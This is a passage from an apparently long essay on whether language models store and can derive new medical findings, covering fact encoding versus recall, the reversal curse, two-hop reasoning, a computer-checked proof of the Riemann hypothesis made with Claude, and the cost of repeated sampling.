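In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce that fact on request. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions about each, and gave it to 13 models from Google and OpenAI. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money.

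To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. In another version, they followed the same passage with a question about the bassist's name. The model answered each version eight times with thinking switched off. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the answers to at least one version were right.

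The requirement for recall was much stricter. The model got no passage and had to answer four questions, all of them correctly more than half of the time. Two questions asked for the bassist in different words, and two asked for the band. The best models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25% to 33%. The table gives results, as shares of all facts, for two of these models and for Google's largest and smallest Gemma 3 models.

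| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14% | 1% | 0.5% | 13% |

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model with a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 72% of the time, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's result. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, because independent failures would be spread evenly across facts and questions, and the actual failures were concentrated among obscure facts and among questions that reversed the order of the original text. Rewording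 a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

The encoding test may also overstate what the weights hold, because a passage about a band contains clues about who its members are. The researchers tried to prevent this by dropping facts that a model could guess from the passage.

### The reversal curse

A model may answer a question correctly when the question follows the order of the training text but fail when the order is reversed. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can produce the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but can't produce the band's name when asked which famous band played its first gig there. One common explanation is that models are trained to predict later words from earlier ones. A sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk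 trains the model to produce the club's name after the band's, but not the band's name after the club's.

GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice tests, the reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. The weights therefore seem to connect the two names in a fact in both directions, at least well enough for a model to pick the right answer from four options, though it has more trouble producing the name without them.

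The direction of a question matters in medicine because a pharmacology paper usually starts with a drug and reports what it does, while a doctor starts with a disease and wants to know which drug to use. The reversal curse probably does no harm with sirolimus and mTOR, because many articles discuss them in either order. It could do harm when a user asks which compound lowers a certain protein, if only one laboratory has reported the effect. The user could instead name each of the roughly 4,000 approved drugs and ask whether it lowers the protein, so that the model has to recognize the drug rather than recall it. There are too many drug-like molecules, about 10^60, to check them all this way.

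### How thinking helps a model remember

Thinking before answering let models trained to do so recall 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. It let them answer correctly on fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model reach what is already in its weights. It also narrowed GPT-5's gap between the two directions of question from 9 percentage points to 2. This is surprising, because a question such as where Oasis first played does not require step-by-step reasoning.

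Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps a model recall facts. They replaced the thinking of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a set of 1,000 short factual questions, accuracy rose from 21% with no thinking to 26% with this filler. The filler carried no information, so the gain must have come largely from the extra computation. Accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

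Real thinking helped more than filler because it brought up related facts. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer from the facts in its thinking. When they gave the model the remaining facts with thinking switched off, it still named the right king.

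False facts that a model recalls while thinking can lead it to a wrong answer. When every fact that the researchers could check in the thinking was correct, 41% of the final answers were right, compared with 26% when at least one fact was false. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Someone who asks about a little-known drug therefore has reason to check the details in the model's thinking.

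Developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics, programming and tool use, so the models may not yet reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that such models by default recall facts less well than they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

### Right answers that never come out

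An earlier experiment seemed to show that some stored facts are almost impossible to get out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied three small models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and one from the French company Mistral. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question they formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, gave every answer a score, and calculated:

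K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Its value depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of generating the answer or of calling the answer true. An internal score comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the numbers the model computes while it processes them. They trained the classifier on other questions so that it could not learn the test answers.

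One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probabilities ranked only three of these pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. The classifier ranked all eight correctly, so its K was 1.

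Across about 1,700 questions, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with internal scores than with the best external ones. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 was right, but the classifier ranked the right answer first once the researchers added it to the list. Some of these first-place rankings may be luck, because a random ordering of six answers puts a given one first a sixth of the time.

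This matters for a cure because the classifier could pick out the right answer only after someone had supplied it. People looking for an unknown treatment have to supply a list of candidates without knowing whether it includes the right one.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation, that the models had encoded these facts but could recall them only in a suitable context. *Inside-Out* put each question in a single wording, without a passage to prompt the model's memory, so all thousand answers to a question came from the same unhelpful context. A related passage or some thinking might have produced the answer in a few attempts. The results from Calderon and colleagues make this plausible but don't prove it, because the team tested other models and did not examine what those models compute internally.

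*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the right answer is often among a model's high-probability candidates even when the model outputs a wrong answer or "unsure". It also found that prompts which allow "unsure" as an answer can suppress correct ones. A user looking for new treatments might accept more wrong answers to see these candidates, but a patient asking about a dose should not.

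### Medical terms in the weights

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) looked for the same pattern in medicine. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs and symptoms of disease, gives every term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, set to always output its most likely next token, gave the right code for only 22 of 800 terms, or 2.8%.

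Random sampling showed that the weights held traces of more codes than this. In a similar catalogue for the functions of genes, the model initially gave the wrong code for 379 of the terms the researchers set aside for testing. When they drew 50 answers for each of these terms, the model gave the right code at least once for about 40 of them. The catalogue has more than 39,000 terms, so 50 uniformly random guesses per term would be expected to find the right code for fewer than one of the 379. The traces also sped up later learning. When the researchers trained the model on the symptom codes, it needed about 3 rounds on average to learn a code it had already produced in sampling, and about 11 rounds for the others.

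Codes are arbitrary labels, so a model can't work one out from its knowledge of the disease. A medical finding, by contrast, usually fits with other things the model has learned, which makes it easier to reconstruct from a partial trace but also easier to invent. The results may be too favourable in another respect, because Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi left out every term that never appears in the catalogues' curated links to the literature, about 40% of symptom terms and 54% of gene terms.

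### Findings that few people ever read

An overlooked treatment is likely to depend on obscure facts, since specialists would probably have noticed a connection between famous ones. Obscure facts are also the ones that models most often store but cannot recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without thinking, it recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. About 35% of all the obscure facts were therefore in its weights but not recalled without thinking, compared with 15% of the popular ones.

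Thinking helped most with the obscure facts and raised their recall to about 83%. If a treatment depends on two such facts and the model recalls each independently, its chance of recalling both is about 40% without thinking and 70% with it, and it would still have to combine them.

A model can recall even an obscure Wikipedia fact much more easily than a detail in one old paper, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training and other websites copy and reword its articles. Li also tested more obscure facts, in some questions asking for a little-known computer scientist's field and one real item connected with that person's work, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not answer these questions reliably for researchers whose work had been cited 10 to 50 times, and many medical papers have attracted less attention than that.

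On the most obscure of Li's seven levels, the best models answered only about 22% to 28% of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. The scores are low partly because Li used models to set the levels and put the questions they got wrong in this one. But thinking made no difference at this level, although it helped at the middle ones. That is what one would expect if the facts are missing from the weights or stored there only very weakly.

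Newer models do not necessarily store more of these facts. Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear improvement over time among models of the same size, although their reasoning improved quickly. A developer can apparently teach a small model to reason better, but a model needs more weights to hold more unrelated facts.

A search engine makes up for much of this, because a model can look up papers it can't recall, but it still has to search for the right thing. Anyone in 1985 could have looked up the effect of fish oil on red blood cells, but people who studied Raynaud's had no reason to. A model that doesn't recall the fish oil findings while working on Raynaud's may never search for them either.

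## Getting from stored facts to a new conclusion

A model may be able to recall every fact that a treatment depends on and still not have the treatment, because nobody has worked it out from those facts. People who conclude that a model's knowledge contains a cure tend to skip this step, assuming that anyone who has the premises already has the conclusions.

### The problem of logical omniscience

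A standard account of knowledge in logic makes the same assumption. On this account, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that the person can't rule out. Someone who sees rain through the window has ruled out every world where it is dry, and so knows that it is raining. Suppose a person knows one statement, and a second is true in every world where the first is. The second is then true in every world the person can't rule out, so the person knows it too. As Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, people in this account know all the logical consequences of what they know. Anyone who had learned the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win. Real people don't know all the consequences of what they know, and philosophers call this mismatch the problem of logical omniscience.

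The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 is 1591, perhaps by noticing that it equals 40² − 3². Far fewer can give the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether people who can answer only the first question know the factors. Similarly, a model might do well when a doctor asks whether fish oil could help with Raynaud's but fail when asked what could help.

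Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. A person with a pencil can multiply two 300-digit numbers in about 300², or 90,000, small steps. A computer that tries possible divisors one at a time might need 10^300 steps to factor their 600-digit product. No known method for ordinary computers is fast enough, though nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible. So someone can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor.

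A person who has a few fast methods can't become omniscient by combining them, as Alan Cobham showed in 1965. He started from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and let people feed the result of one method into another and repeat a method within strict limits. The combinations leave out many functions. They give exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

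Aaronson raises serious objections to his own proposal. One is that the same question belongs to many families. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but 432,150 is easy because it ends in 0. A question about a disease might likewise be hard in general but easy for a reader who notices the right feature. Another objection is that these results describe how the work grows as questions get longer, while a real question has a fixed length. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take something like 10^60 steps, which is infeasible, but the theory alone doesn't show that.

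His argument therefore removes the reason for thinking that a model with the right premises must be able to derive a cure, but it doesn't show that a model can't. We need experiments to find out how much models can derive from their premises.

### Joining two facts

The simplest useful derivation joins two facts, as Swanson did with fish oil and blood. Researchers test this skill with two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question is the subject of the next. A model may have already seen the answer to a question about real people in its training data, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used fictional people. They wrote 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts in separate training documents, with 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the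 two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn what such questions require. They then asked the models two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs, such as in which city Russ's spouse was born.

The test covered four models, including Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All of them learned the individual facts, and they usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from another question.

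Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models fail because training on Russ's marriage teaches them to produce "Hay" as an answer, in a form that they can't use to look up something else. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads "Hay" as part of its input. The order in which a model retrieves the facts alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model has passed the birthplace before it identifies the spouse. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and the models did not get half of the questions right. They still failed when the researchers forced the facts into the right order.

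Models did better in other setups. Llama 3 could sometimes answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with one from its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created her favourite language. Llama 3 answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it recalled.

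Newer models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Few people would have written these combinations down, and guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right without writing out any reasoning. The table shows two later models' scores with the question alone and with filler after it, in this case a count from 1 to 300.

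| Model | Two hops | Two hops with counting | Three hops | Three hops with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores may be a little too high, because Google doesn't let users switch off its thinking and Greenblatt had to use a workaround. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 all the facts it needed as tables in the prompt, and repeated them, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Matching entries in a table is an easier task, but the result suggests that models have more trouble recalling successive facts from their weights than following a chain.

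Small models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Random guessing scores 33%. The best model scored about 50%, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text around the facts.

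These failures are weak evidence about what a model can do when it is allowed to think, as it would be in a search for a cure. But they help explain Patel's puzzle. A person who has read about two conditions with the same symptom may suddenly see a connection while doing something else, whereas a model makes hardly any use of a connection until something leads it to write down the first half.

The tests are also easier than discovery because the question specifies which facts to join. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" shows that the model needs to look up the spouse and then the city. A question about what might help with Raynaud's doesn't show which facts to look up, so even a model that can follow any one path perfectly has to choose which to follow. In the network that Wren built from medical abstracts, an average term had about 190 links, so roughly 36,000 two-step paths and nearly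 7 million three-step paths lead away from it.

### Inferring a fact that nobody stated

Often in medicine, though, no document states the premise, but many show its effects. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can infer a hidden fact from such documents. In one of its five tasks, a model received further training on statements of the distance between various known cities and a city identified only by a code. Afterwards the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning first.

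In another task, each training document recorded one toss of a coin, and the model could later identify whether the coin was biased. In a third, the training data contained only pairs of numbers, each an input to an unknown function and its output, and the model could then write a definition of the function and calculate its inverse. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt. These tasks are closer than the two-hop tests to what the strong claim requires. If overlooked traces of a drug's effect are scattered across thousands of case reports, training alone might give a model some knowledge of the effect.

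However, several features of the tasks made them easier. Distances from three known cities are normally enough to fix a point on a globe, so the data was more than sufficient to identify the city. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to match the code to it, whereas it would have no stored description of an undiscovered disease mechanism. The training documents were also all about the hidden fact. The researchers still found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated hidden structures.

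### Enough time to run any program

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so its weights limit how complicated a conclusion it can derive when it answers without thinking first. That limit doesn't apply to a model that thinks before it answers, because it can keep computing for as long as someone pays to run it.

A model that always picks its most likely token and reads only a limited length of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a very large table could replace it. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory that it could read and write. A simple loop fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model, stored the output and fetched the next prompt. With suitable prompts and no change to the weights, this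 system could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program given enough time and memory.

The loop did some of the computation in that experiment. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removed most of this help. The model used its own output as memory, reading further along the text as it added to the end. The researchers reduced a universal machine to 2,027 rules for replacing symbols and showed that one of Google's Gemini models applied every rule correctly.

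So the weights set no strict upper limit on what a model can calculate. They don't even set a limit on the problems it can solve, provided that a computer can check the answer. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure that solves any such problem if it has a solution. It takes turns running every possible program, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a share of about 1/2^ℓ of the time. Whenever a program outputs something, the procedure checks whether it is a solution. If some program of ℓ bits would find and check a solution in t steps, Levin's search finds one within roughly

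2^ℓ × t steps.

For a given program, 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem gets, so theorists, who ignore constant factors, count the search as being as fast as the best possible program. In practice, this constant makes the search too slow to use. Take a program of 100 bits, about as long as a 12-letter word in a text file, that needs only a million steps. The search could take about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need nearly three times the age of the universe, and each further bit doubles the time. Most useful programs are thousands or millions of bits long.

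A model run in a loop can carry out Levin's search, so it can eventually produce any answer that a program could find and check. A model trained on no medical text could do the same, and so could an ordinary laptop with enough memory. This ability comes from the loop and the memory, and the weights only have to make the model follow simple rules.

The weights do affect how many steps the search takes. Levin's method gives all programs of the same length equal shares of the time. Suppose instead that training has led a model to give the right program a probability of 1 in 1,000. A search that divides its time according to the model's probabilities would need about 1,000 × t steps, or a billion in the example, which an ordinary laptop can run in seconds. Saying that a derivable answer is "in" a model distinguishes that model from others only if it means that the model's weights make the search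 short enough to carry out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best case for the strong claim comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had been trying to prove Riemann's proposal for more than 160 years when Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

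On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Its only direct dependency is Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked proofs. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

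The hypothesis therefore followed from principles that any mathematician would accept, but for more than a century people had those principles and did not know that the hypothesis was true. This is very close to what Patel asked for in 2023.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he describes combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then got much further than he had. Among other things, it suggested how long a chain of constructions called theta lifts had to be. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November.

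Anthropic had already tried the more direct approach. In August, it reported that it had asked a research version of Claude to tackle the hypothesis, and that Claude didn't prove it but found a new related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded at the time that nobody had come any closer to a proof. The axioms were the same in August as in November, so the difference must lie in the model, the computing power, the guidance or the new results of that autumn. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from his skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but thought both must have played a part.

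The result from OpenAI matters for the comparison with medicine because it shortened Claude's search without adding evidence about the Riemann hypothesis. It may well have been too recent for Claude's training data, but because it also followed from the axioms, it added no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality. In mathematics, a hint or a colleague's theorem can only shorten the search.

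A search also doesn't have to find the best derivation. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that a version produced at Anthropic with Claude had cut the proof from 17.5 million lines to about 478,000 by 25 November. The first proof was valid even though it was more than 36 times as long as necessary. Many derivations may lead to the same conclusion, and how hard the conclusion is to find depends on the easiest of them to find.

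Nobody could tell beforehand that the derivation was within reach. Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. Mowshowitz reports that Claude itself, asked about a 40-day period, put the probability at 0.05%. These forecasts would have supported a sceptic who said in October that a model could not possibly derive the result from known principles, so similar confidence about what models can't derive in medicine deserves some suspicion.

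### Why medicine is different

Williams says the ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Even if a model could reason about disease as well as Claude reasoned about prime numbers, it would face a problem that Claude did not.

Even in mathematics, the premises aren't always enough to answer a question. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that it can't be disproved from the standard axioms, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it can't be proved from them either. A perfect reasoner with unlimited time therefore couldn't derive an answer from those axioms.

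The same goes for drugs where the decisive evidence is missing. If the published facts are consistent with a drug working and also with it failing, even a doctor who could draw every logical conclusion from those facts could not tell whether it works.

Long chains of reasoning are also less useful in medicine than in mathematics. Each line of a Lean proof follows with certainty from earlier ones, so the last of 17 million lines is as secure as the first. Most biological inferences have exceptions. For example, a drug that blocks one protein usually lowers the level of another, which often reduces inflammation, which may relieve the symptoms. If each step in a 20-step argument has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is a 36% chance that every step is right. Swanson's chains had two steps, and trials of his conclusions still gave mixed results.

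Reasoning from the well-established laws of physics might avoid this, but it would take far more computation than is available. If a computer could simulate a patient accurately, it could check whether a drug works, and finding a cure would become a search problem like the ones that Levin's procedure solves. A human body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms, and programs that simulate molecules usually move forward in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). If each atom needs 1,000 operations per step, simulating one second of one patient's life takes about 7 × 10^45 operations. AI chips perform very roughly a trillion operations per joule, so all the world's AI data centres, at 30 gigawatts, might manage 3 × 10^22 operations a second and would need about half a million times the age of the universe to simulate that one second.

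A useful simulation of a patient wouldn't have to include every atom, just as engineers don't simulate bridges atom by atom. It could track cells, or the amounts of a few hundred proteins. But the laws of physics don't directly give the numbers it would need, such as how fast a tumour's cells divide or how strongly a protein in the liver responds to a drug. Researchers have to measure these, often in the kind of patient they want to treat. If they guess instead, the cure that the simulation returns could depend on the guess.

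## Searching by repeated attempts and many questions

Even when a model can derive a treatment from its stored knowledge, it may do so only once in a thousand attempts, or once in a trillion. Anyone looking for the treatment then has to ask the same question many times, or ask many different questions, and pay for each attempt.

### Every text has some probability

A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. As *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) points out, every token gets some probability, because e to any power is above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. The strong claim is therefore trivially true, since with enough sampling, any cure that can be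 put into words would appear, even from an untrained model with random weights.

Suppose the cure takes 500 tokens to describe. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each of them a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so the text has a probability of about 10^-2500. If a trained model gives the tokens a (geometric) average probability of 10%, the text has a probability of 10^-500. Training has improved the odds by a factor of about 10^2000, but the text is still too unlikely to find by repeated attempts. If every atom in the observable universe had made a trillion attempts a second since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 10^110.

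This calculation is too pessimistic, because the reader doesn't need one particular wording of the cure. The relevant probability is the combined probability of all the texts that describe the cure correctly. Suppose that at each step, the tokens that keep the description correct have a combined probability of 95%. The whole 500-token answer is then correct with a probability of 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion. Raising the probability per step to 99% can make the search practical, because the answer is then correct about once in 150 attempts.

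Many programs also change the probabilities before they pick a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Developers use these methods because most tokens with tiny probabilities are mistakes, and there are so many of them that a model would otherwise often pick one. But the methods also remove good tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which assigns "is" a probability of 96% after "My name". With p set to 95%, GPT-2 can never write "My name was".

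In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often such settings would rule out the token a human writer had chosen. Across five models, keeping the top 50 tokens ruled out 8% of the writers' choices, and keeping the top 10 ruled out 18%. The losses with these settings were highest for Wikipedia articles, which have a more specialised vocabulary than the news and fiction in the test. If each token in a 500-token passage had an independent 8% chance of being ruled out, the chance of the whole passage surviving would be less than 1 in 10^18. The researchers warn against this kind of calculation because the exclusions may not be independent, and a model can often express the same idea in other words.

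A drug's name is harder to replace. If the first token of the right name ranks 60th, a program that keeps only the 50 most likely tokens will never produce the name at that point, however many times it tries. With such settings, the claim that every cure must eventually appear is false. Users can turn truncation off, but the model will then make more mistakes. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) shows that any probability threshold discards some tokens that could correctly come next, along with the mistakes.

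### The price of repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt gives the right answer. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one right answer, called pass@k, is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts. The table assumes a price of one cent per attempt.

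| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $3 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | $30 billion |

One cent buys a fairly short answer. If the model has to think at length and each attempt costs a dollar, every cost in the table is 100 times higher. A drug company could still easily afford the search if each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, but hardly anyone could if the chance were one in a trillion.

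Nobody knows p in advance, and failed attempts provide little information about it. For some of the questions in *Inside-Out*, a model gave no right answer in 1,000 samples, which is good evidence only that p is below about 0.3%. After a million failures, p could still be one in ten million, which would make the search feasible, or it could be zero.

Random guessing also scores well under the formula. A program that knows no medicine and names one of the 4,000 approved drugs at random on each attempt would have a 95% chance of naming any given drug within about 12,000 attempts, at a cost of $120. A printed list of the drugs would also include it, for less money. So the price of generating the right answer means little unless we also count the wrong answers that someone has to rule out.

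### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling on a large scale. Google's small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. A stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

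But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers believe these models had seen less code in training. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, because the test checked only the final answer, which is often a small whole number.

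For many models and tasks, the share of problems solved, c, roughly followed a formula in which a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the test:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Once a model has solved most of the problems, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unsolved share by about the same factor, a relationship called a power law. This is surprising because the formula for pass@k implies that the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster.

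Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after 10 attempts is 0.1%, and after 100 attempts it is practically zero. But across a large collection of problems whose chances of being solved in one attempt, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts and still 1% after 100. The easy problems are soon solved, and nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with a very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the number of problems near p = 0 follows one too.

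Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, showed that a different assumption fits the same curves, namely that attempts are not independent and each adds less than the one before. In Levi's formula, k attempts count as only 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ independent ones, where κ measures how quickly their value declines. If κ is 1, a million attempts are worth about 14. Levi offers this as a convenient description, and it is probably not what happened in the experiments, since random samples from the same model and prompt are independent. But it is a useful warning for people who vary the question, because a model that is wrong about a disease may repeat the same mistake however the question is worded.

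### Why the curve does not forecast one disease

Extending such a curve would not reliably predict how many attempts a cure would take, because the curve is an average over many problems and a disease is a single problem with its own p. In results that Brown and colleagues published for 127 schoolchildren's word problems, one of Meta's Llama 3 models solved each of 126 problems in more than 20% of attempts, but solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000. After about 30 attempts per problem, the curve would reach about 99%, but the last problem would need about 2,300 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

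Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improved on the usual way of extending the curves. They assumed that the values of p follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes, and chose the shape that best fitted the observed successes. They also spent more attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were much closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts than those from a fitted power law. But 10,000 attempts per problem were too few to measure success rates well below one in 10,000, and the rate for an undiscovered cure might be that low.

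Assuming a shape also adds information that the data may not contain. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem with p = 1/500 and 16 at a problem it can never solve. It will probably fail every time on both, but with 1,000 attempts it would have an 86% chance of solving the first. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that testing more problems doesn't generally fix this. Two collections of problems, however large, can give exactly the same pattern of successes in 16 attempts and very different results in 1,000.

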